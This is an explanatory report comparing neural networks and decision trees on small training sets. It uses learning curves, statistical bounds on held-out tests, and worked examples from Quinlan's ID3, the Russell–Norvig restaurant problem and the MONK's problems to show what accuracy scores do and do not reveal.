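# Neural Networks and Decision Trees on Small Training Sets: What Learning Curves Show and What They Leave Unchecked

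## Learning curves, held-out tests and two kinds of model

In supervised machine learning, a program builds a model from a training set of examples that already carry the right answer, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", or patient records with a diagnosis attached. Decision trees and neural networks are two long-established kinds of model. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to single attributes, such as a loan applicant's income or age, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf with an answer. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A person can copy out a small tree as a list of rules, but looking at the numbers in a network rarely explains how it produces its answers.

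Neural networks and decision trees trained on small sets, of a few dozen to a few thousand examples, often reach similar accuracy on new examples. If their scores match, how much one gives up by choosing the neural network, which nobody can read, depends on what the score measures.

### The learning curve and the generalisation gap

A learning curve plots a model's error, or its accuracy, on new examples against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the formal version. Take a learning algorithm A and a training set S_n of n examples, drawn at random from some source. The algorithm turns the set into a model, A(S_n). The risk R of that model is its average penalty over everything the source can produce. If a wrong answer costs one point and a right answer nothing, R is simply the probability of a wrong answer. A single training set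 may be lucky or unlucky, so the definition averages over all training sets of the same size:

C(n) = E[R(A(S_n))]

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has the whole source of examples. Experimenters usually estimate it with repeated random splits. For each split, they draw n examples from the available data, train a model on them, and test it on the rest. The share of correct answers in that test is the held-out accuracy, and its average over the splits is one point on the learning curve. Repeating the process with other values of n gives the other points.

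Viering and Loog warn that an algorithm's best settings, such as the number of hidden units in a network or the depth of a tree, can depend strongly on n. When comparing a network with a tree, tuning these settings once and keeping them fixed can make either model's curve look worse than it would with settings tuned for each n. Two curves can also cross, so the model that is ahead at 100 examples may be behind at 1,000. Most curves improve steadily with more data, though not all do.

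In this report, "learning curve" means a plot of performance against training-set size. Many papers on neural networks use the term for a plot of performance against training steps, which Mohr and van Rijn (2022) call an iteration curve in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*. An iteration curve shows how much an algorithm can learn from a fixed number of examples.

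The generalisation gap is accuracy on the training set minus held-out accuracy. A program that stores its training examples and guesses on everything else scores 100% on the training set and, on a balanced yes-or-no question, about 50% on new examples, a gap of about 50 points. A small gap doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that always predicts "no" has almost no gap.

### Growing a tree

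In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) explained his program ID3 with a table of 14 Saturday mornings. Each row gives the outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), the temperature (cool, mild or hot), the humidity (high or normal) and whether it was windy. Nine mornings are labeled P, meaning suitable for some unspecified activity, and five are labeled N.

ID3 first needs a test for the root of the tree. It measures how mixed the labels are by their entropy, which for a share q of P labels is

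H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy is 1 bit for an even mixture of two labels and 0 for a group with a single label. The 14 mornings, nine P and five N, have an entropy of 0.940 bits. Splitting them by outlook gives five sunny mornings (two P, three N) with an entropy of 0.971 bits, five rainy ones (three P, two N) also with 0.971 bits, and four overcast ones, all P, with 0. The weighted average is 0.694 bits, so the split reduces entropy by 0.246 bits, which is its information gain. Humidity would gain 0.151 bits, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 puts outlook at the root. It then repeats the procedure within each of the three groups until every group has one label.

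The finished tree has five leaves and three tests, none of which uses temperature. It classifies overcast mornings as P, sunny mornings as P if the humidity is normal, and rainy mornings as P if there is no wind. The four attributes allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 different mornings. The training set contained 14 of them, but anyone can read off the tree's answer for all 36.

The tree's fit to its 14 mornings is unremarkable because, as Quinlan points out, the procedure always finds a tree that fits every row unless two identical rows have different labels. Usually many such trees exist, and he preferred simple ones because a complicated tree may be fitting coincidences in the data. Mislabeling a single overcast morning increases the size of the smallest tree that fits the table from 8 nodes to 12. One of his remedies was a statistical test that stops ID3 from splitting on an attribute that might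 well be irrelevant.

His evidence that ID3 worked came from tests on held-out examples, each of which gives one point on a learning curve. In a chess endgame problem with 715 distinct cases, trees grown from a random 20% of the cases classified more than 84% of the others correctly. In an easier problem with 1,987 cases, the figure was 98%.

### Training a network

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that still underlies neural network training. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. It passes the total x through a smooth function such as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose output is always between 0 and 1. Hidden units lie between the input and output units, and the training set specifies no correct values for them.

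Training starts from small random weights and repeats four steps:

1. Feed in an example and compute every unit's output, layer by layer, up to the final answer (the forward pass).
2. Compare the answer with the correct one. The error E is half the sum of the squared differences.
3. Work back from the output layer with the chain rule of calculus, to find how much E would change if each weight changed slightly (the backward pass, or backpropagation).
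4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E.

The experimenter can take step 4 after each example or first add up the results of step 3 over the whole training set, as Rumelhart and colleagues did. The procedure does not select attributes or write rules. It can get stuck at weights from which no small step helps, though Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely did serious harm.

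### Why a held-out test needs no understanding of the model

Suppose a finished model is tested on m fresh examples from the source, and its chance of being wrong on each one is R. The number of errors then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin, and the observed error rate has a standard deviation of √(R(1 − R)/m), as Hsu (2023) sets out in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*. This result does not depend on how the model works inside. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, accordingly treats a fixed classifier "without worrying about how it was obtained".

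Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* proves that a held-out test can bound the true error rate of any classifier, on data from any source. His running example is a rule that forecasts "not rain" every day and makes 38 errors in 100 forecasts. Although the rule uses no meteorology, the test puts its true error rate between 30% and 47%, with at least 80% confidence.

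Hoeffding's inequality turns the coin-tossing argument into a simple guarantee. Write r for the error rate on the test examples. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) state it in their lecture notes, for a single fixed rule, in this form:

P(|r − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

For 95% confidence that the estimate lies within 5 points of the truth, ε and the right-hand side are both 0.05. Solving for m gives ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 740 test examples, whether the model is a tree with five leaves or a network with a million weights. To be within 1 point with the same confidence, the formula requires about 18,400.

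Small datasets seldom leave 740 examples for testing. With 100, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only a margin of about 14 points either way. That margin has to cover the worst case, a true error rate near one half, so the estimate can usually be tighter for a model with a good score. If the model gets 90 of 100 answers right, the estimated standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points, and the usual 95% interval is 1.96 times that, about 6 points either way.

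Even this is slightly optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests on models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 test examples, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend, among other methods, Edwin Wilson's interval, which for 90 correct out of 100 runs from about 83% to 94%. The usual formula fails on a perfect score, where it gives a margin of zero. For that case, Langford's upper bound on the true error rate is ln(1/δ)/m, where m is the number of test examples and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. At δ = 0.05, a model that answers all 100 examples correctly could still have a true error rate of 3%.

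The margin of error is even wider when comparing two models. If a tree and a network each score 90% on separate tests of 100 examples, the margin on the difference between their scores is about 8 points. Testing both models on the same examples and comparing their results example by example usually narrows it. A claim that the network's curve has "reached" the tree's should include a margin for the difference.

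This guarantee requires the test examples to be drawn independently from the source the claim is about. Langford calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" in his framework, and remarks that his weather example strains it because neighbouring days resemble each other. A test on one hospital's patients supports a claim about that hospital's patients. The guarantee does not cover another hospital's patients, and theorems that extend it to a different source need further assumptions about how the two sources are related.

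Researchers must also settle on a model before they consult the test set. If they score twenty models on the same examples, each with a 5% risk of a misleading result, they should expect about one misleading result. Choosing the model with the best score then favours one whose score was improved by chance.

An error rate also doesn't show which kinds of input the model gets wrong. Suppose 1% of a source's inputs are of some rare kind, and the model gets all of them wrong. More than a third of random tests with 100 examples would contain no such input.

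### Three checks beyond sampling

Reading a model, or checking it by hand, means working out from its parts how it answers any input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) sets a strict standard that a person, given the input and the model's parameters, should be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. The Saturday tree easily meets this standard, but not every tree does, and the paper suggests that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network. It also distinguishes the effort of running a model once from the model's size. A tree that is 20 tests deep takes at most 20 steps to run on one input but can have over a million leaves to read.

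Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, limits the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them readable. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people recruited online ran trees, logistic regressions (models that take a single weighted sum) and small neural networks by hand. The largest network was more than they could manage. Running a model on one input is easier than understanding how it behaves on all inputs.

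An exhaustive test runs the model on every possible input, so it doesn't require reading the model. Usually there are too many inputs to test. Quinlan described his chess positions with 49 yes-or-no attributes, which allow about 560 trillion combinations, but the 1.4 million positions in that problem gave only 715 distinct descriptions, so 715 runs would cover them all. The tester also needs the right answer for each input. Without those answers, the test produces a complete table of the learned function (the model's mapping from inputs to answers) but doesn't show whether that function is correct.

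The third check is a mathematical proof, which covers all inputs without running them. Rumelhart and colleagues gave one for a small network that detects whether a row of six on-or-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. The network has two hidden units. They trained it on all 64 possible patterns, in 1,425 sweeps, which left no patterns for a held-out test. They then examined the weights and found that, for each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical pattern therefore add up to zero. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off, and the output unit comes on.

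The remaining step is to show that no other pattern can balance. On each side of the middle, the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4. Every subset of 1, 2 and 4 has a different sum, so each of the eight half-patterns on one side produces its own total, and only its mirror image cancels it. Any other pattern leaves a remainder, which switches on one of the two hidden units because they have the same weights with opposite signs. That unit then suppresses the output. The same argument would work for a longer row with weights of 8, 16 and so on, even one with too many patterns to test exhaustively.

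### The same function in two forms

A score, an exhaustive test and a proof of correctness all concern the function a model has learned, while readability depends on how the model represents that function. The same function can be represented in many ways. For example, the Saturday tree is easy to build as a network. One hidden unit turns on for overcast mornings, another for sunny mornings with normal humidity, and a third for rainy mornings without wind. The output turns on if any of them does. With weights chosen by hand, this network is about as easy to read as the tree.

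A network trained from random weights could give the same 36 answers in a much messier way. Several hidden units might each respond a little to temperature, with effects that never change the final answer. Someone reading the tree can see at once that temperature is irrelevant, but someone reading the network would have to work it out by arithmetic across all the units or run the 36 cases. Backpropagation does nothing to prevent this, because two sets of weights that give the same outputs have the same error E, however tangled one of them is.

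A network is sometimes clearer than a tree. For the symmetry problem, a tree that tests the inputs in mirror-image pairs needs 22 leaves for six inputs and 3,070 for twenty, while a network needs only two hidden units in both cases. ID3 would do badly on this problem because no single input carries any information about symmetry. Every gain at the root is therefore zero, and with Quinlan's safeguard against irrelevant attributes, the program would stop at a single leaf labeled "not symmetrical". That tree is easy to read and classifies 56 of the 64 six-input patterns correctly (87.5%), but it gets all eight symmetrical patterns wrong.

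Any function on a finite set of inputs can be written as a tree, so one could try to translate a trained network into a tree and read that. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) cites 1996 work by Craven and Shavlik that did this by training trees to mimic a finished network's predictions. It argues that an ordinary network seldom reduces to a simple tree, because nothing in its training favoured one. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) addresses this by adding a training penalty based on the average number of tests in a tree that reproduces the network's answers. A mimic tree is only as good as its match with the network, and that match is usually estimated from a sample. If the two agree on 95% of inputs, the tree misrepresents the network on the other 5%.

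## The restaurant problem, where a tree and a network learn from a hundred examples

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* tests several kinds of model on one small problem, deciding whether to wait for a table at a restaurant. Ten attributes describe each visit. Six are yes-or-no: whether there is a suitable alternative nearby, whether the restaurant has a bar to wait in, whether it is Friday or Saturday, whether the diner is hungry, whether it is raining, and whether he has a reservation. The number of patrons (none, some or full) and the price range have three values each. The type of food (French, Italian, Thai or burger) and the host's estimate of the wait have four each. That makes 2⁶ × 3² × 4² = 9,216 possible inputs.

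The book gives the right answer for 12 of them, taken from Russell's own experience, and a learning program has to guess the other 9,204. These are the 12 visits, with five of the ten attributes:

| Patrons | Hungry | Type | Fri/Sat | Estimated wait (minutes) | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Burger | No | 0–10 | No |
| None | No | Thai | No | 0–10 | No |
| Some | Yes | French | No | 0–10 | Yes |
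| Some | No | Burger | No | 0–10 | Yes |
| Some | Yes | Italian | No | 0–10 | Yes |
| Some | Yes | Thai | No | 0–10 | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Thai | No | 30–60 | No |
| Full | Yes | Thai | Yes | 10–30 | Yes |
| Full | No | French | Yes | Over 60 | No |
| Full | No | Burger | Yes | Over 60 | No |
| Full | Yes | Italian | Yes | 10–30 | No |
| Full | Yes | Burger | Yes | 30–60 | Yes |

### The tree from twelve visits

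Russell waited on six of the 12 visits, so the entropy at the root is 1 bit. Splitting by type of food gains nothing, because he waited on half the visits in every group: one of two for French and Italian, and two of four for Thai and burger. Splitting by patrons leaves no uncertainty about the two visits with nobody there, when he left, or the four with some people there, when he waited. Only the six visits to a full restaurant remain mixed. He waited on two of them, which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits. The average entropy after the split is (6/12) × 0.918 = 0.459 bits, so the gain is 0.541 bits. The next best attribute, the estimated wait, gains 0.208 bits, so patrons goes at the root.

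Among the six full restaurants, five attributes tie at a gain of 0.252 bits: hunger, type, price, reservation and estimated wait. The book's tree uses hunger. For the four hungry visits that remain, the best attribute is type, which was worthless at the root and now gains 0.5 bits. A last test, on the day of the week, separates the two Thai visits. The finished tree has eight leaves:

- If the restaurant is empty, leave.
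- If it has some patrons, wait.
- If it is full and the diner is not hungry, leave.
- If it is full and he is hungry, wait for French food or a burger, leave if the food is Italian, and wait for Thai food only on a Friday or Saturday.

This tree fits all 12 visits and ignores six of the ten attributes, but the answer at one of its leaves is arbitrary. The table has no hungry visits to a full French restaurant, so for that leaf the program uses the most common answer among the four visits one level up. Those visits are split two and two, so the program picked the answer at random. The French leaf covers 384 of the 9,216 inputs.

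Russell and Norvig also print the rule that Russell actually follows, as a larger tree with 13 leaves. He leaves an empty restaurant and waits in one with some patrons. In a full one, he goes by the host's estimate:

- Up to 10 minutes: he waits.
- From 10 to 30 minutes: he waits, unless he is hungry, has an alternative nearby and it isn't raining.
- From 30 to 60 minutes: if he has an alternative nearby, he waits only on a Friday or Saturday. If he hasn't, he waits if he has a reservation or there is a bar.
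- Over 60 minutes: he leaves.

Russell's rule does not use the type of food, so the learned preference for Thai food at weekends is a coincidence in the 12 rows, although the textbook describes it as an interesting and previously unsuspected pattern.

Both trees are readable, so they can be compared leaf by leaf. They disagree on 1,716 of the 9,216 inputs, which means the learned tree is right on 81.4%. All of its mistakes occur when the restaurant is full, and there it is wrong 56% of the time. A tree with a single test, which waits whenever anyone is in the restaurant, would get 87.5% right. The authors point out one of the faults. The program had no example of a full restaurant with a wait of under 10 minutes, and in that case its tree has the diner leave if he isn't hungry, when Russell would certainly stay. They expect more examples to correct such mistakes.

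### The two learning curves

Russell and Norvig drew the tree's learning curve by generating 100 examples at random and averaging accuracy over 20 random splits for each training-set size from 1 to 99. Accuracy rises to 95%, and they thought it might rise further with more data.

The network in this comparison is small. *Neural networks*, the set of lecture slides for the book's second edition, labels the network's curve "MLP with 4 hidden units" (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network with at least one hidden layer). The book's original code, which the repository *aima lisp* dates to 1995, has the same design. A test script in that code, preserved in the archive of the Debian operating system as *test-learning.lisp*, builds the restaurant network with ten inputs, four hidden units and one output.

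According to the slides, backpropagation finds an exact fit to 100 restaurant examples. The network's accuracy on held-out examples also rises with the size of the training set, though the book's caption describes the tree as slightly better. The tree has an advantage here because a tree produced the labels. The slides describe multilayer networks as good at complex pattern recognition, "but resulting hypotheses cannot be understood easily".

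In the book's code, preserved in Debian's *nn.lisp* (2002), each unit in the network has one weight per input and one for its bias. The four hidden units therefore have 4 × 11 = 44 weights and the output unit has 5, for a total of 49. With so few weights, a patient person with a calculator could run the network on one restaurant visit in a few minutes.

Finding out what the network does in general is much harder. In the tree learned from 12 visits, a single leaf gives the decision for when the restaurant is full and the diner isn't hungry. In the network, those two facts fix only two of the ten inputs, and the other eight can take 1,536 combinations of values. Each input affects the totals of all four hidden units, which may push the output in opposite directions, so no single weight corresponds to "leave if not hungry". The network also has only one input per attribute, so the four types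 of food have to share one numerical scale. This imposes an order on them, such as placing Thai between Italian and burgers.

Different values of the 49 numbers can also produce the same function. The four hidden units can be put in any of 24 orders without changing the output. One can also reverse the sign of all the weights into a hidden unit and cancel the effect by adjusting the output unit's weights. With four hidden units, that gives 2⁴ = 16 variants of each order, so at least 384 different sets of weights generally compute the same answers.

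### A majority vote among eleven inputs

The same slides contain a problem on which the tree does worse than a network. The inputs are 11 yes-or-no values, and the answer is yes if more than half of them are yes. The network is a perceptron, which has no hidden units; a single unit adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. According to the slides, the perceptron learns this majority function easily, while decision-tree learning "is hopeless". On the restaurant data, the tree learns easily, but the perceptron can't represent the function.

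Both results follow from the form of the two models. For the perceptron's failure, take four evenings at a full restaurant with an estimated wait of 30 to 60 minutes and no reservation, with everything else the same:

| | Alternative nearby | Fri/Sat | Bar | Russell's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Wait |
| B | No | No | Yes | Wait |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Leave |
| D | No | Yes | No | Leave |

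A and B together contain one "yes" in each column, and so do C and D. Whatever the weights are, the totals for A and B must add up to the same number as the totals for C and D. It is therefore impossible for the totals for A and B to both be above the threshold while those for C and D are both at or below it, as the correct answers require. A hidden layer removes this limit because the output unit no longer depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs.

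A perceptron can represent the majority function exactly. With a weight of 1 on each of the 11 inputs and a threshold of 5.5, the unit turns on when six or more inputs are yes, so it is right on all 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations of inputs.

An exact decision tree for the same function needs at least 924 leaves. The path to any leaf labeled yes must include at least six inputs that are yes, because otherwise the untested inputs could all be no and the label would be wrong. There are C(11,6) = 462 ways to choose six of the 11 inputs, so 462 combinations of input values have exactly six yes values. Each of these combinations must end at a leaf whose path tests all six of its yes values, so no two can share a leaf, and the tree needs at least 462 yes leaves. By the same argument, the 462 combinations with exactly six no values require at least 462 no leaves.

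A tree can reach this minimum by testing the inputs in order and stopping once it has found six of either kind. There are 1, 6, 21, 56, 126 and 252 yes leaves after 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 tests respectively, which add up to 462. For 21 inputs, the tree needs 705,432 leaves, counting both yes and no, while the perceptron needs 21 equal weights.

With 100 training examples, a tree can have at most 100 leaves that contain an example, far fewer than 924. Over all 2,048 input combinations, splitting on any one input gains the same small amount, 0.044 bits, so chance differences in a small sample decide which input goes at the root. The resulting tree is a list of rules about particular inputs, although every input matters equally in the true function. A person could read those rules without guessing that the answer depends on a count.

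The perceptron is easier to check by hand, even after training has left its weights unequal. If all the weights are positive, the hardest yes case has only the six inputs with the smallest weights turned on, and the hardest no case has only the five with the largest. If the six smallest weights add up to more than the threshold and the five largest add up to less, the unit computes the majority function correctly in all 2,048 cases.

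Other functions that depend on the number of yes inputs can also require large trees. The extreme case is the parity function, which returns yes if that number is even. Changing any one input changes the result, so every path must test all 11 inputs, and the tree needs 2,048 leaves. A single perceptron can't compute parity either, but a network with 11 hidden units can. The first unit turns on if at least one input is yes, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their values, starting by adding the first, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. It returns yes when the total is below one half.

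A tree is readable when the function can be described briefly as tests on single attributes. Russell's restaurant rule can be, because he and Norvig wrote it as a tree. The rule "refer the patient if at least six of these eleven symptoms are present" is just as easy for a person to understand, but as a tree it would fill many pages.

### How noisy the curves are

Weatherwax (2009) wrote a program that repeats the restaurant comparison between a tree and a perceptron, and published it with notes and problem solutions from working through the textbook. For each training-set size from 10 to 100, in steps of 10, the program generates a fresh training set, fits both models and tests them on a fresh set of the same size. Each point is the average of ten such trials.

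At the left end, each trial has only ten test examples, so a model can score 60% or 70% but nothing in between. The first point on each curve averages ten trials, or 100 answers. If the model's true accuracy at that size were 70%, the average would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points and a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. The true margin is wider, because ten different training sets of ten examples produce models of quite different quality. A 5-point lead for the tree here means five more correct answers out of 100. At the right end, the average rests on 1,000 answers, and the margin for a model that is 95% accurate shrinks to about 1.4 points.

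Russell and Norvig's own design has the opposite weakness. They had 100 examples for both training and testing, so a training set of 99 left only one to test on. Twenty trials at that size produced 20 test predictions, and one more or one fewer mistake changed the average accuracy by 5 percentage points. Their 95% is more convincing as the approximate accuracy over the last part of the curve than as the accuracy at its final point. Neither design needed to be this noisy, since a program that generates examples can generate as many test cases as needed.

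A second program by Weatherwax, which runs the comparison on the majority function, has a different flaw. At each size, the perceptron starts every trial after the first with the weights from the previous trial, while the tree starts from scratch. By the tenth trial with ten examples, the perceptron has trained on up to 100 examples, compared with ten for the tree. The perceptron's lead in the plot therefore exaggerates how quickly it learns from a small sample, although the leaf count of 924 is a separate reason to expect the tree to do badly.

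### Which 461 rows?

Suppose there were no noise and a model's true accuracy were exactly 95%. If all 9,216 inputs are equally likely, the model gets about 461 of them wrong. The number of ways to choose 461 inputs from 9,216 has nearly 800 digits.

Some of those ways are much worse for the diner than others. The 461 mistakes might be spread thinly across many kinds of evening. Or they might all occur at full restaurants, if the model handles empty and half-empty ones perfectly, as the tree from 12 visits does. The model would then be wrong about 15% of the time in the only situation where the decision is difficult. Since the one-test tree already scores 87.5%, a curve that reaches 95% mostly reflects how well the models do on easy cases.

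The tree and the network can also have equal scores but give different answers. If both are 95% accurate, they might make the same 461 mistakes or entirely different ones, in which case they would disagree on 922 inputs. Their learning curves don't show how much the mistakes overlap. A person who knows the problem can check a small tree for a bad leaf, as Russell and Norvig did when they noticed the missing short waits. In a network, the same fault would be spread across 49 weights.

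The figure of 461 also assumes that every input is equally likely, which is more realistic for randomly generated examples than for real restaurant visits. Full restaurants with hour-long waits are presumably more common on Saturdays, and some combinations rarely occur. If half of the 9,216 combinations made up only 5% of visits, a model could be wrong on all 4,608 of them and still score 95% on a representative sample of visits.

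Russell's rule gives the right answer for every possible input, so the uncertainty about the rows was avoidable in this problem. Testing the 49-weight network on every input would find all its mistakes in well under a second.

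## The MONK's problems, where a network was tested on every possible input

In July 1991, researchers at a summer school in Corsendonk Priory, Belgium, agreed to compare their learning methods on three problems with few enough possible inputs to test a model on all of them. They named the problems after the priory's monks. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991) published the results that December in *The MONK's Problems*. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the exercise as a first international comparison of learning algorithms.

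Each input describes a robot by six attributes. Its head and its body can each be round, square or octagonal. It smiles or doesn't, and it wears a tie or doesn't. It holds a sword, a balloon or a flag, and its jacket is red, yellow, green or blue. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 432 possible robots. In each problem, a hidden rule gives the answer "yes" or "no" for every one of them:

- **MONK-1:** yes if the head and body have the same shape, or if the jacket is red. This holds for 216 robots.
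- **MONK-2:** yes if exactly two of the six attributes have their first value. The first values are a round head, a round body, a smile, a tie, a sword and a red jacket. This holds for 142 robots.
- **MONK-3:** yes if the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or if the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal. This holds for 228 robots.

The organisers drew training sets of 124, 169 and 122 robots at random. For MONK-3 they gave 5% of the training examples (six robots) the wrong label. The test set for each problem was all 432 robots, correctly labelled.

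### The scores and the people behind them

An advocate of each method ran it, often the person who had invented it. Thrun and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison less biased than one in which a single researcher runs a favourite method against other people's. Thrun (1991), in *International Comparison of Learning Algorithms*, the email that announced the report, listed results for more than twenty methods and variants, including these:

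| Method | MONK-1 | MONK-2 | MONK-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, backpropagation | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Network, backpropagation with weight decay | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Network, cascade correlation | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Tree, ID3 | 98.6% | 67.9% | 94.4% |
| Tree, ID3 without windowing | 83.2% | 69.1% | 95.6% |
| Tree, TDIDT | 75.7% | 66.7% | not listed |
| Tree, Assistant Professional | 100% | 81.25% | 100% |
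| Rules, AQ17-DCI | 100% | 100% | 94.2% |

Thrun ran backpropagation, and Scott Fahlman ran cascade correlation, which adds hidden units one at a time during training. TDIDT is a plain version of the tree-growing procedure that ID3 uses. With windowing, ID3 grows a tree from part of the training set, adds examples that the tree gets wrong, and grows it again.

These scores depend heavily on who ran a method and how. Windowing alone raised ID3's score on MONK-1 by 15 percentage points. Two teams ran the same tree program, ID5R, on MONK-2 and reported 61.8% and 69.2%, a difference of about 32 correctly classified robots.

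The advocates could also favour their own methods. The team behind the AQ family of rule learners had the test sets as well as the training sets, and it reported only the programs it thought suited to each problem. For one program on MONK-3, it chose an error tolerance because that setting "produced better results than other tolerances that were tried". Some of its members had also designed the robot domain.

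MONK-1 shows how a tree can go wrong on a simple rule. Splitting on jacket colour is a good start, since every robot with a red jacket is a yes. Among the other colours, a third of robots are a yes whatever the shape of the head, and the same is true of the body, so neither attribute has any information gain until the tree has tested the other. The tree that TDIDT grew from the 124 examples next tests what the robot is holding if the jacket is yellow, and whether it wears a tie if the jacket is green, though both attributes are irrelevant. It compares head with body straight away only for blue jackets. This fault is visible in the printed tree and caused most of TDIDT's 105 mistakes.

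### Counting to two

Thrun and colleagues give the sizes of the two classes in the MONK-2 test set as 190 and 142, but 190 is a misprint for 290. A robot belongs to the smaller class if exactly two of its six attributes have their first values. For each pair of attributes, the number of such robots is the product of the numbers of other values that the remaining four can have. A smile and a tie give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 robots, for example, while a round head and a red jacket give 2 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 4. The 15 possible pairs add up to 142, which leaves 290 of the 432 robots for the other class.

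So a program that always answers "no" scores 290 out of 432, or 67.1%. ID3 scored 67.9%, which is about three robots better.

ID3 chooses attributes one at a time, and in this problem no single attribute predicts the answer well. Across all 432 robots, 26% of those with red jackets are a yes, compared with 35% of those with any other colour. That is the most informative split available, and its gain is about 0.005 bits. In a random sample of 169 examples, a four-valued attribute with no connection to the answer would gain about 0.013 bits on average by chance. The order of tests in the tree therefore depends mostly on which robots happened to be in the training set.

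Further splits don't help either, because the count changes whenever an attribute switches between its first value and another. Suppose a tree reaches a leaf without testing whether the robot smiles. That leaf covers pairs of robots that differ only in their smile, and the smiling robot in each pair has one more first value than the other, so they can't both have exactly two. Any leaf labeled "yes" that covers more than one robot is therefore wrong about some of them. ID3 gives every value of an attribute its own branch, so a fully correct ID3 tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 142 robots whose correct label is "yes", and the training set contained only 64 of them.

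Resemblance to a training example is almost useless for predicting a robot's answer here. Each robot differs from 11 others in a single attribute. For a yes robot, an average of 3.8 of those 11, or 34%, are also yes robots, compared with 33% of all robots.

A network can count directly, as the perceptron did for the majority function. One built by hand for this problem can have 17 inputs, one for each value of each attribute, and two hidden units that each add up the six inputs for first values. One hidden unit turns on if the total is at least two, and the other if it is at least three. The output unit subtracts the second from the first, so it turns on only when the total is exactly two. This network has 39 weights, counting biases, and 22 of them are zero. Backpropagation has to learn the weights from examples, but it can use all 169 examples to learn the same few sums. A tree has to divide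 the examples among its branches. After it tests jacket colour, head and body, it has 36 groups with an average of fewer than five examples each.

MONK-2 is difficult because of the attributes supplied, but a readable model can still solve it. AQ17-DCI builds new attributes from the old ones, and its standard list includes the number of attributes that have a given value. It found that the number of attributes with their first value determines the class, and it printed a correct rule in three short lines. With that number as an extra column, ID3 could have solved MONK-2 with a single test.

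### Training robots in the test set

ID3's 67.9% is also higher than an ordinary held-out score would be, because the 432 test robots include the 169 it trained on. If ID3 classified all 169 correctly, as it normally does when the labels contain no mistakes, then only 124 of its roughly 293 correct answers were on the 263 robots it had not seen, an accuracy of 47%.

The training set contained 105 of the 290 robots whose answer was "no", which left 185 among the 263 unseen robots. Always answering "no" would have scored 70% on the unseen robots. Guessing at random, with "yes" as often as in the training set, would have scored about 55% on average. Each training example ID3 got wrong would mean one more unseen robot it got right, but it would have had to miss 61 of its 169 training examples to reach 185. If TDIDT's tree got every training example right, it got 119 of the 263 unseen robots right,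 or 45%.

The overlap between the training and test sets is large enough that a program could score well without learning a rule. A program that stored the 169 training examples and answered "no" to everything else would get 169 + 185 = 354 robots right, or 81.9%. That beats every decision tree in the comparison, including Assistant Professional's 81.25%.

On MONK-3 the overlap has the opposite effect. A model that reproduces all 122 training labels also reproduces the six wrong ones, which count as errors on the test set, so it can't score above 426 out of 432, or 98.6%.

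A perfect score needs no such correction, since a model that classifies all 432 robots correctly must have classified the 263 unseen ones correctly. For any other score, the reader has to separate the seen robots from the unseen ones. OpenML, an online library of datasets, has made this easier to overlook by merging the original training and test sets into one table, although it also offers the original split. For MONK-2, the merged table has 169 + 432 = 601 rows, and 169 robots appear twice. If a researcher holds out a random tenth of the rows, about half of the held-out rows will have an exact copy in the training set.

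### Wrong labels and weight decay

Backpropagation's only errors came on MONK-3. It got 30 robots wrong without weight decay and 12 with it. Weight decay adds a charge for large weights to the error E that training tries to reduce:

E + (λ/2) × (the sum of all squared weights)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When training updates a weight w with step size η, the penalty adds −ηλw to the change, which pulls the weight slightly towards zero. A weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it away from zero.

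This helps when some labels are wrong. To fit one mislabelled robot among correctly labelled neighbours, a network usually needs large weights that switch its output within a small region. Fitting a single example reduces the error too little to offset the penalty on those weights, while fitting a pattern shared by dozens of robots reduces it by far more than the penalty on the weights required.

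The same thing can happen to a rare but genuine pattern. Of the 228 yes robots in MONK-3, 216 have a jacket that isn't blue and a body that isn't octagonal. The other 12, which have octagonal bodies, green jackets and swords, are covered only by the other half of the rule. A model that learned only the common half would score 420 out of 432, or 97.2%, the same as the network with weight decay. One of the AQ programs, AQ17-FCLS, also scored 97.2%, and its printed rule for "yes" contains only the common half. Another AQ program found a rule for octagonal robots with swords, but it rested on three training examples, while six training examples had wrong labels.

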